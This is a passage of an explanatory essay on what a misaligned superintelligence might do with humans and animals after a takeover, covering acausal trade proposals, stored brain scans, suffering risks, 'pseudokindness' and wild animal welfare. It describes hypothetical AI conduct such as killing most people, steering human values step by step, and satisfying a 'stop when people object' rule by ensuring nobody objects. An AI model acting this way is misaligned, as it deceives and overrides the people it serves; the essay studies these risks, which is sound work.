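Matolcsi was responding to Soares's 2022 essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Soares argued that a superintelligence would cooperate with humans only when doing so got it more of what it wanted, and not, as some people had hoped, because clever agents cooperate with one another. If it faced a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, it would take whatever it could, since the rock would do the same thing either way. People who release an AI without being able to tell whether it will keep its promises are in the same position as the rock.

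Soares also doubted that a simulation could fool an AI. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation people could build today, and things like a real stock market's reaction to superintelligent trades would be very hard to fake. Any simulators might also be as likely to reward the AI for making corkscrews as for being nice to people.

Soares considered a version in which people ask the AI for half the universe and use it to run simulations and pay rewards. The AI would refuse, because refusing leaves it with everything, while agreeing leaves it with half plus perhaps another 1% as a reward. Matolcsi accepts this arithmetic but asks for only one planet and offers ten in return, paid from worlds where people won. The simulators would also be far more advanced than people are today. Matolcsi thinks an AI wondering who would simulate Earth at this exact moment would naturally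 think of humanity's successful descendants.

Soares then questioned whether the winners would have enough resources for the deal. Suppose that civilizations like ours succeed in a share *q* of all the worlds that count, and that sparing people takes a share *c* of a losing world's resources. The winners must offer more in total than the AIs give up, so if they offer a share *x* of their own resources, the deal requires *qx* > (1 − *q*)*c*. Matolcsi estimates that an AI delayed by a year would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. If the winners would give a millionth of their resources to make up for that, the deal works as long as *q* is above about 1%.

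Soares thought *q* might be far smaller. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history continually splits into equally real branches. A person can be 50% confident that humanity will succeed, even though nearly all the branches from today turn out the same way. If success required 75 quantum coin flips to go right, *q* would be 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 in 10²³. The winners couldn't obtain a single star for the losers even if they traded away everything they had.

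Greenblatt and Matolcsi thought this was incompatible with Soares's own choice of career. Whether he was born depended on some tiny accident decades ago, so if his work reduces the risk by one part in ten billion, a few coin flips back then would have changed humanity's chances by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 flips might well be enough if they came 50 years ago, but he had been thinking of people who can already hear the AI's factories coming. Winners whose history split from ours long ago are more common, but they have far more doomed populations to choose from and less reason to think of us as themselves.

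Others suggested a kind of insurance pool, in which any species that solves alignment rescues those that don't. Greenblatt guessed that evolved species, rather than AIs that had replaced them, might control half of all resources. Soares expected the required contributions to be large, because species would tend to fail for the same reasons. Matolcsi thought our willingness to contribute helped to save us, because it was evidence that other species would be willing too. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry someone out of a burning building and takes part of the credit.

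Another commenter noted that an AI could run simulations too. After winning, it could simulate many young AIs and reward the ones that ignored people, to reassure its younger self that ignoring people was the right choice. Matolcsi replied that it would have to offer more than humans who were willing to give up many planets for one Earth. The commenter also thought that an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips everywhere should consider only the winners' chance of success and how much they offered, not the number of simulations. Matolcsi agreed, but thought the first AI to take over might reason more simply, based on how likely it was to be in a simulation.

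People might also break their promise. When afraid of dying, they would gladly give up a few planets in some other world to be saved, but after a million safe years they might see no reason to do so. Wei Dai, a commenter who has worked on the decision theory behind such deals, said that nothing people do now can bind their descendants. Matolcsi thought that an adult who had solemnly promised as a child to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on action figures would probably keep the promise. That seems plausible for an adult with plenty of money, but less so for a civilization that sees every galaxy as a place for more happy lives.

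Soares and Matolcsi ended in partial agreement. Soares had claimed that winners couldn't tell which doomed civilizations had really existed, so they would waste their payments on imaginary ones. Matolcsi convinced him that winners could look for real young species in their own territory that were about to build a misaligned AI. But Soares thought this made the simulation unnecessary. Aliens could hide and pay an AI two stars for giving one to its makers, or they could get the same result by showing up, buying the makers for one star and giving them another. He therefore still thinks of the scheme as a sale to local aliens, though he accepted that a meaningful share of the buyers might be honouring an agreement.

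None of this helps to align an AI. As Habryka pointed out in the same discussion, trade can only spread the benefits of success to worlds that failed, so some worlds have to align their AI first. The deal seems most likely to work if success is fairly common and sparing people takes few resources. Even then, what people got would depend on what the buyers asked for.

### What buyers would want

In the comments under Greenblatt's notes, one participant compared the AI's position to Pascal's wager with many gods who want different things. Some buyers might offer more for a humanity that had stayed free and had its own star system. Others might care about people but prefer a pristine stored copy to a population that had spent millions of years developing in poor conditions. Buyers with a purely intellectual interest might also want the stored copy. Still others might want a pleasant zoo that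 also served some purpose of their own.

The participant thought the AI would do best to store everyone and see which buyers turned up, because a free population would appeal only to a few very specific altruists. Even kind buyers might see people roughly as people see trees, wishing them well but moving them without asking for their consent.

Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people regard as nearly as bad as death. He expected much of the money to come from buyers who wanted to give people what those people wanted, and he thought some buyers might pay to prevent treatment that people consider worse than death. He also thought an AI might be able to make such deals before its industry killed anyone. The other participant replied that aliens could care about so many different things that their wishes were unlikely to match those of people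 now alive.

Greenblatt's point about the highest bidder works best for something the AI can sell only once, such as a living population. But an AI could sell scans of the same eight billion people to a hundred buyers, and if ninety-nine were kind, the hundredth could still do what it liked with its copies. A kind buyer could prevent this only by buying exclusive rights and somehow making sure the AI kept no backup. So trade makes it more likely both that some version of each person ends up somewhere good and that some version ends up somewhere bad.

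### Life as a copy

If nobody ever runs a stored scan, the person experiences nothing good or bad, just as if they had died. On a suffering-focused view, storing the scan therefore does no harm in itself. The danger is that someone may run it later, and the person has no say in who does so or why.

Uploads might live very well. They wouldn't age or catch diseases, and could have homes and landscapes that no physical reserve could match. Uploads who lived together would also have real friends and could do real work, so their lives would lack most of what people dislike about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions. In the 2020 survey, 77% of the philosophers who answered said they wouldn't enter the machine. All of this assumes that uploads are conscious. If they aren't, nothing in their world is good or bad for anyone.

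Whoever runs an upload has more power over that person than any jailer has ever had. They can pause the person, delete them or run them a thousand times faster. An interrogator could question someone, restore an earlier save and try again with a person who remembered nothing. A rebel restored in the same way wouldn't know that their plan had already failed fifty times. Like a dictator in a reserve, a ruler of uploads might never die, and the prisoners couldn't escape by dying because the ruler could restore them.

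Matolcsi's scheme would create some of these people. Its simulated worlds need inhabitants who live through an AI takeover without the AI noticing anything odd about them. Matolcsi would rather use actors or characters with no inner experience. If that proved impossible, everyone who really suffered would get an afterlife good enough to make them glad to have existed. Matolcsi acknowledges that some people think later happiness can't make up for some harms.

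### Could people now alive end up in torment?

Sotala and Gloor argue in *Superintelligent AI and Suffering Risks* that some futures would be worse than a future with no one in it, and that people with many different values have reason to prevent them. Most discussions of these futures are about new minds that an AI might create, but one writer asked whether such futures could also include people alive today, or copies of them.

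The writer gave three reasons for thinking that plain extinction is more likely. First, if an AI's goals are close to random, very few of them involve humans. Second, a goal that requires particular human minds is much more complicated than a goal of making paperclips. If it took 200 more bits to describe, a standard way of favouring simple hypotheses would make it about 10⁶⁰ times less likely. Third, most people who work on AI safety worry mainly about extinction.

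The writer didn't find this entirely reassuring, because developers train AIs on human data and for human purposes, so the AIs' goals won't be random. An AI might learn spite from people, or learn values that are nearly good but wrong in some important way. Nick Bostrom has suggested that even an AI that wanted only paperclips might run conscious simulations of people to study how they think. But it would have little reason to simulate any particular person, and Bostrom expected it to discard the simulations once it had nothing more to learn from them.

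Some people take hope from the fact that keeping copies of people would require very few resources, but another commenter concluded that the AI might use those copies for experiments if it found this even slightly more valuable than other uses of the resources. Someone else objected that hardly anyone in the field expects people now alive to suffer as much as possible. That may be true, but an experiment can be terrible for its subject without being designed to maximize suffering.

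The reasons for expecting extinction are also much weaker once scans exist. The complexity argument shows that an AI is unlikely to come up with particular human minds by chance, but an AI that has stored everyone wouldn't need to. It could use the stored people to help answer a question even if it had no goal about humans. Slight kindness would protect them if the AI cared about what they wanted, because people don't want to be experimented on. An AI that had stored them to sell would protect them only as far as its customers paid it to.

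Kind customers could put people in danger. If someone will pay to have humans treated well, a hostile AI can threaten to treat them badly unless it gets paid. Greenblatt mentions threats as one of the few reasons anyone would harm a powerless group, and says the results would probably be worse than death. One commenter thought such blackmail would become likely in a world with 10 to 100 AIs, if any of them cared about people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists research on AI designs less prone to destructive conflict as one of the most robust approaches. Never giving in would remove most of the incentive to make threats, but the victims would still suffer if someone carried one out.

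## People altered, or helped in ways they would reject

An AI could spare everyone, give them a few stars and go to great lengths to please them, and still leave them with lives they would have dreaded. Soares mostly doubts that an AI would care about weaker beings at all. But he also argues that even if it cared a little, this wouldn't help much, because there are many ways to care about people and most of them go badly.

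Soares made this case in his 2023 exchange with Christiano, much of which reappears in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* He used "pseudokindness" to mean giving existing weaker beings what they want, because he thought "kindness" had too many other associations. Giving a toddler every sweet it asks for satisfies its preferences, but few people would call it kind.

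Soares and Yudkowsky think an AI could easily pick up some human values and miss others, rather than having them all with a very small weight and giving people a billionth of an ideal future. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the taste for novelty. It would work out the best possible day and have everyone relive it again and again. They don't expect this mistake, because engineers who could get everything else right could almost surely also keep the AI from acting until they had finished. They use the case only to show how much harm one missing value could do if an AI got exactly what it wanted.

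### Three ways to give someone what they want

Suppose a 16-year-old's closest friend has died. She says she never wants to miss anyone again, and she spends most nights watching old videos of the two of them. If she had twenty years to think about it, she would probably want the grief to ease, but she wouldn't want to lose the ability to miss people.

| What the AI satisfies | What it does for her |
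|---|---|
| Her stated wish | Removes her ability to miss anyone |
| Her revealed preference (what she chooses in practice) | Makes her endless new videos of her friend |
| Her extrapolated volition | Helps her through the grief and otherwise leaves her as she is |

In each case, the AI could truthfully claim to be giving her what she wants. Soares doesn't doubt that a superintelligence could work out what she would want on reflection, but it would also have to care about that rather than about her words or habits. He thinks there are so many versions of pseudokindness that the one that respects people's extrapolated volition looks like a small target. He adds that most people don't yet realize they should prefer that version.

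A participant in a later discussion listed more candidates for what counts as a person's preferences, such as what they would write down after an hour's thought and a talk with friends, or whatever urges they have at this moment. An AI that acted on momentary urges might copy everyone's state of mind at a moment of bliss and keep the copies frozen there. Babies are a puzzle under almost any of these definitions. A baby wants milk and company but has no wish to grow up, and Soares asks whether an AI that satisfied the baby's preferences would let it age.

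### A wish budget for people who aren't ready for it

Soares gives the example of an AI that spends a trillionth of its resources on granting people's wishes. He expects that only the most careful and conscientious people would stay alive and well. He points out that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some might commit to them permanently if they had the power.

The supplement has two versions of this. In one, everyone shares a world, the AI grants any wish within a small budget of energy and matter, and humanity ends the first time someone wishes everyone dead. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance each year of seriously making that wish, there would be about eight such wishes a year, and the chance of a first year without one would be e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, each person's yearly chance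 of making that wish would have to be below about one in 11.5 trillion.

In the other version, the AI keeps people apart so that they can't kill one another, and each person can ruin only their own mind or life. If everyone has a 1% chance each year of making a wish that permanently ruins theirs, 37% of people are still unharmed after a century. After a thousand years, only about 345,000 of the eight billion are.

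These risks are invented, and both calculations assume that nobody can take a wish back. A waiting period and a way to undo wishes would save most people, though not someone whose wish had removed their desire to undo anything. An AI that cared how people's lives went would think of these safeguards immediately. The AI in these examples may fully understand what will happen, but it only cares about granting wishes.

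### Frozen values, steered growth and granted revenge

Soares and Yudkowsky give several more examples, which they stress aren't predictions. They expect that no AI would start down this path, and that if one did, the result would be much weirder than anything they describe.

In one example, the AI governs humanity for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, when AI training began in earnest. By comparison, an AI that had fixed the values of 1800 would still enforce slavery across much of the world and keep women from voting almost everywhere. In another example, the AI lets people change but nudges them towards its own odd preferences, until they become something they would once have found twisted.

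A commenter in a separate discussion pointed out that two almost identical goals would lead to these two mistakes. P₀ is what people want at the takeover, Pₜ is what they want *t* years later, and Fₜ(P) is how well the world in year *t* fulfils a set of wants P.

| What the AI tries to maximize | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The sum of Fₜ(Pₜ), so that people in each year get what they want in that year | It changes people to make them easier to satisfy |
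| The sum of Fₜ(P₀), so that every year fulfils the wants people had at the takeover | It holds later generations to wants they no longer have |

While an AI is weak, either goal makes it behave like a nice person, because it can do little except help people with what they want now. The two goals lead to different behavior once the AI can reshape people or stop them from changing. The commenter's extreme example of the first mistake was a world of people who value suffering for the glory of their overlord.

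Another participant replied that people already want their preferences to keep developing, and want to resolve the ones that painfully conflict. If P₀ includes those wishes, the second AI would have to let people change. It would still need to decide which changes are development and which are damage. People already disagree about this, for instance when a relative joins a strict religious order.

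An AI that gives people what they want might also satisfy their spite. In another of the supplement's examples, the AI builds a small habitable world and fulfils all the preferences people seem to have, including wishes for revenge that they might have outgrown. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, partly because of sadists. A victim's preferences are usually stronger than a sadist's, but if a million people would each slightly enjoy seeing one hated man punished, an AI that just added up satisfied preferences might punish him for as long as they went on enjoying it.

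### Editing people the way people would edit nature

In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky argue against the hope that an AI would preserve people as they are, the way conservationists try to preserve species. They say conservationists would change a great deal if they could. Jewel wasps, screwworm flies and botflies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae cause terrible pain as they eat their way out. Given the technology, most people would at least want the larvae to supply an anaesthetic, or would have the insects lay their eggs in plants. Many would happily get rid of the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills half a million children every year.

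Someone could make all these changes and still sincerely love nature. An AI might just as sincerely want to preserve humanity, yet find some human states of mind abhorrent. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine that it might create a new breed of humans without loneliness, or without music. The music example is more unsettling because hardly any human would consider music a defect.

People who say they respect weaker creatures can still want to change them in surprising ways. In the 2023 discussion, one participant claimed to feel a moral obligation towards bacteria and to respect the "artistic intent" of their genomes, and apparently concluded that all bacteria should survive but go vegan.

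People want to change screwworm flies because the larvae eat other animals alive. An AI would need a quite different reason to remove music, since music does no comparable harm. An AI could also ask people what they think of its plan, which nobody can do with a fly. The comparison with parasites is therefore good evidence that a wish to preserve something can coexist with a wish to change it, but much weaker evidence about how an AI would treat creatures that can explain why they object.

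### Idealized humans and better beings

An AI might also ignore existing people. Habryka expects that if an AI cared about anything human-like, it would be an idealized version. Animals sometimes respond more strongly to an exaggerated signal than to the real thing. In experiments by the biologist Niko Tinbergen, herring gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head. Similarly, an AI's concept of a human might fit something unlike any real human. Habryka speculated that for a language model, this might be a mind far better than people at producing internet text. He thought few such creatures would count as human by his own standards.

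One participant replied that the relevant kindness is towards things that already exist, because they exist, which is different from making new creatures to be kind to. Another said that a nice person isn't trying to be as nice as possible, so an AI that cares about weaker beings needn't seek out the most extreme object of concern. That is a fair description of nice people, but it would be less reassuring about an AI of the kind Byrnes expects, which pursues its aims as far as it can.

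A writer argued in 2026 that even a noble-sounding moral principle could lead an AI to replace people. Humans often justify putting themselves above animals by pointing to their intelligence, their art or their greater capacity for happiness. A superintelligence that learned this reasoning could likewise put humans below beings that were cleverer and happier, with richer art and no mental illness. The AI would still give sensible answers about whether to save a puppy or a person, because neither is better than a person. But when it planned the future, people might matter to it about as much as squirrels matter to someone planning a dam that will flood the squirrels' valley. The writer concluded that developers should commit AIs specifically to humanity's continuation, much as a nation looks after its own people.

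One reply to the argument is that moral standing has a threshold. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that if everyone above the threshold counts equally, superhuman beings would be our moral equals. They could still deserve priority if they differed from us in kind, or if their lives were so much richer that they mattered more in practice. Utilitarians favour humans over mice for the second reason. The 2026 writer thought a threshold might not save people, since an AI could use all its resources to create as many beings as possible just above it.

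As that last worry shows, the argument is dangerous even if the new beings are no better than people. If an AI waited a month to get everyone into shelters, it would lose a quarter of a galaxy. At 10 billion people per star, that could have held roughly 6 × 10²⁰ people, or about 80 billion possible people for every person alive. An AI that gave possible and living people equal weight would let everyone alive die rather than wait, unless it also reserved a fixed share of its resources for those who already exist. An AI that made this choice could have learned its concern from human moral writing, but it still wouldn't be slightly kind in Christiano's sense.

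*AI 2027* describes a stranger version of replacement. In the ending where developers keep racing, AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, hunt down the survivors, and store scans of the victims' brains. By 2035, laboratories and data centres cover Earth's surface. Bioengineered human-like creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in something like offices all day, looking at readouts of what the AIs are doing and "excitedly approving of everything".

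The creatures exist because they satisfy some of the drives of Agent-4, the misaligned AI that has remade Earth to fit its idea of utopia. An AI that was rewarded in training for impressing people could plausibly end up with a drive like this, and the easiest way to satisfy it would be to make an audience that is always impressed. Such creatures could thrive without any benefit to humans, just as the popularity of corgis hasn't helped wolves. There are hundreds of millions of dogs today and only a few hundred thousand wolves. The scenario is fiction, not evidence that this would happen, but it shows how an AI could still want something related to humans in a world where every human is dead.

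### Asking people, and stopping when they object

Christiano thought ordinary kindness includes a safeguard against most of these outcomes, because people usually consult the creatures they want to help and try a different plan if the creatures really dislike the first one. He thought some utilitarians might, without reflection, "help" humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but that this was an unusual feature of utilitarians.

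Christiano asked Soares to imagine humans approaching a weaker species that they had no reason to kill. The creatures are very alien, but they can communicate clearly and their preferences are about as coherent as ours. One of them hopes that the humans care a tiny bit about being nice and will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain that the humans will have strong opinions about how the creatures should live and will transform their society in a way as bad as death. Christiano argued that the second creature has little reason to be so sure.

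In his view, the helper doesn't need to solve philosophy first, because in practice respecting someone's preferences often means respecting their autonomy and what they want in their actual situation. That may fall well short of their extrapolated volition, but it only has to avoid outcomes they would consider as bad as death. He therefore thought it was very misleading to say that such help requires precisely the right form of caring and that such caring is very rare.

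Soares and Yudkowsky partly agree that the target could be simpler than it looks. An AI's goal could in principle refer to humans and to whatever they are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser, so nobody would have to list every human value and weight each correctly. But Soares and Yudkowsky think this is far beyond current training methods and that several of the concepts involved would be easy to get wrong.

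Carlsmith's essay on being "nicer than Clippy" (Clippy is a nickname for an AI that wants only paperclips) connects autonomy to ordinary politics. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who buy paperclips and fill their garages with them. Neighbours in a liberal society may think this is a waste, but they leave the sect alone. For Carlsmith, being nice includes giving other people's preferences some weight in their own right and helping people on their own terms when it takes little effort. He admits that the boundaries are hard to draw, since parents have a lot of authority at home but may not torture their children there. He also doesn't claim that many other kinds of mind would arrive at the same ethic.

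History contains some terrible exceptions to Christiano's rule. Between the 1880s and the 1990s, about 150,000 Indigenous children in Canada went through residential schools that aimed to replace their languages and customs. Many of the people who ran the schools believed they were helping, though greed and contempt also played a part. Parents objected, and in 1920 the government made school attendance compulsory for their children. The government apologized in 2008, which fits Christiano's view that people don't endorse such help once they think about it properly, but by then the schools had operated for over a century.

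Most people wouldn't want to take their friends apart and reassemble them more attractively, even if they could. But a participant in a later discussion thought humans had learned to care for one another this well only through generations of complaints from people who had suffered from bad care and had enough power to make others listen. In the participant's view, a medieval person who suddenly became all-powerful would probably make their loved ones miserable, and after a takeover, people couldn't force an AI to listen to their complaints.

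Today's developers give users a little of this power by training models partly on people's ratings. But a rating only records whether someone liked an answer, so an AI that learned to seek good ratings could get them either by improving its help or by changing what people like.

### Leaving people alone

If an AI isn't sure how to help, it can help less. One participant asked Soares why the worst case wouldn't be to leave the weaker beings as they are. Someone who is afraid of ruining an alien society needn't offer it any new power or wisdom. The same participant argued that doing right by someone means doing what *they* would consider right by them. A helper who cares about others' preferences can therefore also respect how they want to reflect and change.

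Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought the starting point should be boundaries rather than preferences. He would ask which outside influences a person or society can accept without being corrupted. He thought a helper who wants to satisfy preferences will keep looking for more ways to intervene.

A hands-off AI would avoid most of the mistakes described so far, although people could still harm one another. In one of the supplement's examples, the AI scans everyone into a simulated world and then leaves them alone, and the first people to master the simulation rule it as dictators until the stars die out. An AI could prevent that with very modest interference, such as guaranteeing that anyone can leave. The AI would also have to be cautious, which requires it to regard a change people would hate as a mistake. An AI that simply likes people better without music would have no reason to be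 cautious about removing it.

### People who agree to every step

Soares replied that he worried more about creatures liking the help too easily than about them disliking it. Their preferences aren't very consistent, so they "endorse each step of the chain" and end up somewhere they would have rejected if anyone had extrapolated their volition at the start. He was much more sceptical that an AI would care even slightly about extrapolating weaker beings' preferences correctly than that it would care about satisfying them in some sense.

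A man might accept a treatment that helps him worry less, a year later one that makes criticism hurt less, and then one that makes him enjoy the AI's company a bit more than his wife's. If each change preserves 99% of his character, 300 changes leave about 5% of it. He might never object, because the earlier treatments have changed the judgment he uses to decide on each new one.

Whole societies can be led to outcomes they would reject, even when nobody edits their minds. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, when voters disagree about two or more separate issues, someone who controls the agenda can usually lead them from any policy to any other. The voters choose between two policies at a time, and a majority prefers each new policy to the one before. The proof assumes that voters don't look ahead, but looking ahead would be very difficult if a superintelligence controlled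 the agenda.

A rule of stopping when people object would therefore prevent some of the outcomes above and miss others.

| Outcome | Would the rule prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Someone wishes everyone dead | Yes, if the AI asks the others first |
| Someone wishes for something that ruins their own mind | Only if they can still object afterwards and the AI can undo it |
| People get revenge on those they hate | Yes, because the victims object |
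| The AI enforces the values of the 2020s forever | Yes, once later generations object |
| The AI steers how people grow | Mostly not, because they come to like it |
| The AI breeds new people without music | Not if it asks only the new people |

An AI could also follow the rule while defeating its purpose. Carlsmith discusses the general worry that if AIs accept limits on their actions but still want particular outcomes, they may find the nearest plan that the limits don't block. For example, an AI forbidden to alter anyone who objects might make sure that nobody objects.

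But a person's earlier self doesn't have an automatic right to veto what they become. Most eight-year-olds, for example, would be appalled by an adult life of office work and kissing. In Christiano's summary, people who are more willing to let AIs' values shape the future argue that our ancestors' values changed in ways they would sometimes have preferred to avoid, and that we have benefited. Soares's case is sinister because a much more intelligent being chooses the steps for where they lead, and the people taking them don't know this. Honesty would remove much of the danger. If the AI told the man at the start where 300 treatments would take him, and let him refuse the whole series, it would respect his autonomy in a way that asking about one treatment at a time would not.

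The examples clearly support Soares and Yudkowsky's claim that caring about people in *some* sense isn't enough, but they are much weaker evidence about how likely a bad kind of caring is. One could list just as many ways for parents to ruin their children, yet most children turn out all right, because the way parents care isn't picked at random. Nobody knows whether training would give an AI a kind of caring that is closer to random. Christiano's side is stronger on the crude and violent outcomes, since those require an AI that ignores people's protests, but people may not protest slow change, so Soares is stronger there.

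### Altered people who suffer and altered people who are content

Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI drastically rewires them without consent. This category would include both a woman who loses her love of music but then lives happily for a thousand years and a man in endless torment, so it doesn't separate good lives from terrible ones.

The outcomes that a respectful AI would find hardest to avoid seem to be mostly ones in which people are content. People whom an AI has steered for centuries may have pleasant lives and get what they now want. If only feelings matter, they are doing well. If getting what one wants matters, how well they are doing depends on whether their original wishes still count. If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, people who can no longer hear music have lost something, and people who can no longer feel lonely may have lost a reason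 to look for friends.

Some people would welcome a few of the changes. The philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that humanity should use biotechnology to abolish suffering. An AI that altered people so that they no longer felt misery would carry out much of his programme, though without asking anyone. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering could reasonably prefer this to a reserve where people keep their present capacity for pain.

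The altered people most likely to suffer are those whose feelings the AI doesn't consider. They include people harmed when the AI grants someone else's wish for revenge, and people whose minds were damaged by having their own wishes granted. They could also include creatures that an AI designs for how they look or behave. Breeders gave bulldogs flat faces because people find them appealing, and many bulldogs struggle to breathe because of it. The approving creatures in *AI 2027* might feel delighted all day or only act delighted, and an AI that wanted approval for its own sake would have no reason to care which.

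## Animals and wild nature kept alive

In *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, the pseudonymous plex (2024) argued that if AI killed everyone, we could not take comfort in the thought of forests growing back over the cities, as some people do when they imagine humanity dying out in a nuclear war. A war would leave sunlight and soil for whatever survived, but an AI would still be there, competing with the forests for sunlight and atoms, and would be far better at using them. It could also mine the millions of tons of rock under every square metre of Earth's surface and launch them into space, so in the end there might be no planet for anything to live on.

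Greenblatt replied that this was much too confident. He thought that a takeover would probably leave some humans alive, and that survivors with even a few resources could easily preserve some nature. But plex was asking only whether an AI that had killed every human would spare other life.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, described how nature might outlast humans. Many people value conservation, and it may be a fairly simple goal to point an AI towards, so an AI could have that goal even if its other values had gone wrong. If that AI could seize power only by killing all humans, it might do so and leave the animals, which can't switch it off or build a rival. plex put the chance that nature outlasts human extinction by AI below 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt put it at about 1%, partly because he didn't fully trust his own picture of the situation. But he put nature's chance of surviving in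 the tens of percent if the AI killed most people and kept a few.

Most of the hope for wild nature therefore lies in futures where some people survive too, and it depends on how the AI keeps them. If the AI left Earth in sunlight for people's sake, whales would survive even if it didn't care about them. But nearly everything else would die if the AI moved people into shelters while the oceans boiled, or stored them as scans.

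### What the AI would have to care about

Animals could fare in four quite different ways, and each would require the AI to care about something different.

| What happens to animals | What the AI must care about |
|---|---|
| The AI destroys all life, or all except people | Nothing on Earth, or only people |
| It preserves wild nature as it is | Species or ecosystems, or people who want nature left alone |
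| It preserves wild nature and reduces the suffering there | Individual animals, or people who want to help them |
| Surviving people go on farming animals | Human wishes, with little weight on what the animals want |

An AI would need to keep less of nature alive if it valued species than if it valued ecosystems. It could preserve a species by keeping a few hundred animals, or perhaps only frozen embryos, but preserving ecosystems would require whole living forests and reefs, including their predators and parasites.

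The last row fits badly with Christiano's definition of slight kindness, since his own example was cows. Farms hold about 40 billion land animals at any time, or five for every person, along with 125 billion fish and 230 billion shrimps (Taylor 2023, *What AI could mean for animals*). An AI that gave these animals' wishes serious weight could hardly let people keep eating them. It could avoid the conflict between people's wishes and the animals' by supplying meat grown without animals, which would take very little of its resources.

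Animal farming would be more likely to continue if the AI respected only human wishes and some people insisted on food from real animals. It could also continue if the AI neglected people and they had no substitute for that food. But without synthetic fertilizer, survivors would have little grain to spare for livestock, and the huge sheds of chickens and pigs would probably disappear.

If an AI picked up any concern for nature from its training, it seems more likely to care about species and ecosystems than about individual animals. People mostly praise wild places when they write about them. The biologist Simon Eckerström Liedholm of Wild Animal Initiative, which promotes research on wild animal welfare, cites a review of about 70 AI ethics guidelines and policy documents. Only two explicitly mentioned animal welfare. None of about 70 university courses on AI ethics covered AI's effects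 on animals, though one covered wildlife preservation. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic has since added the welfare of animals and all sentient beings to the list of things Claude should weigh.

### Why wild lives might mostly be bad

People usually picture wild animals as adults. According to the Wikipedia article *Wild animal suffering*, critics complain that nature documentaries focus on adult predators and prey and play down parasites and early deaths.

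In many species, most animals die young. If a population stays the same size, each pair of parents leaves on average two young that live to breed. A pair of frogs that produces 10,000 eggs in a lifetime will therefore lose about 9,998 of them before they can breed. Some are eaten, and others starve, dry out or die of disease. If most of those that hatch can suffer, and if such short lives contain more pain than pleasure, then far more of these frogs have bad lives than good ones. Wild animals that reach adulthood also go hungry in winter and carry worms, ticks and infections that no one treats.

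In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to show mathematically that suffering should exceed enjoyment in nature. In a toy model of his idea, one young animal in a thousand succeeds in breeding, and natural selection requires success to feel better than failure by some fixed amount. Feelings use energy, so selection favours whatever mixture of reward and pain creates this gap with the least energy. The balance of enjoyment and suffering then depends on how fast energy use rises with the intensity of a feeling.

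| Energy used by a feeling | Total enjoyment compared with total suffering |
|---|---|
| Proportional to *x*^1.5 | About 1,000 times as much enjoyment |
| Proportional to *x*² | Equal amounts |
| Proportional to *x*³ | About 32 times as much suffering |

In the middle row, the one success feels 999 times as intense as each of the 999 failures, so the totals cancel out. When failure is very common, making every failure agonizing takes a lot of energy. In 2019, Zach Groff and Ng found an error in Ng's original model. The corrected version doesn't settle whether there is more suffering or enjoyment, and nobody has measured the energy that feelings use.

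The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit also think that people have been too quick to assume wild lives are miserable. An animal that spends most of its time exploring, feeding or resting may be enjoying itself, and many of the young die as eggs, before they can feel anything. Wild Animal Initiative, in an essay on transformative AI, says that for most kinds of wild animals, scientists don't know whether they are sentient, let alone how to measure their welfare. Measuring stress isn't enough, because stress can rise with pleasure as well as displeasure. Eckerström Liedholm thinks it somewhat more likely than not that wild animals' experiences are bad overall, but he is very uncertain. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, since high infant mortality is a good reason to worry but doesn't show how good or bad the average hour of a wild animal's life is.

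### Insects and adding up

By Taylor's figures, a million billion mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish live in the wild. There are 10,000 times as many arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans. If arthropods feel nothing, nearly all the apparent suffering in nature is not real. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* says that if only vertebrates and a few large invertebrates such as octopuses are sentient, humans could cause most of the suffering on Earth. If dust mites and copepods (tiny crustaceans) suffer significantly, most suffering occurs among wild animals instead. The paper's author knew of no good estimates of whether human activity makes these creatures more or less common.

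An AI that cared about every creature and added up their welfare could be dangerous to people. If it gave each arthropod a billionth of the weight of a person, arthropods would together count as much as 10 billion people, more than everyone alive. Eckerström Liedholm calls this risk the "tyranny of the tiny". If the AI followed this reasoning to its extreme, it might accept the death of all humans as minor collateral damage while it improved the lives of copepods. Reducing suffering in wild nature would require concern for individual animals, but people might not survive an AI that had this concern and no special concern for humans.

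Not everyone accepts this kind of adding up. Nobody has a common scale for a shrimp's pain and a wolf's, and the weights people choose are largely guesses. The psychologist Richard Ryder, who coined "speciesism", rejects the sum altogether. He calls his view painism. He argues that pains in separate individuals don't combine into a larger pain that anyone feels, so the worst-off individual matters most. One animal in agony would then matter more than a trillion slightly uncomfortable flies. The worst agonies might be on farms or in laboratories, so someone with this view would care a great deal about whether surviving humans went on farming animals, even if farmed animals were a minute fraction of the animals on Earth. They would still worry about preserving the wild, because animals die terrible deaths there too.

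### If AI goes well for people, does it go well for animals?

EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (March 2026) invited people to vote on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.) The debate was mostly about AI that serves people rather than AI that overthrows them, but it also bears on what human survivors would do with animals if a slightly kind AI gave them a share of its resources to use as they liked.

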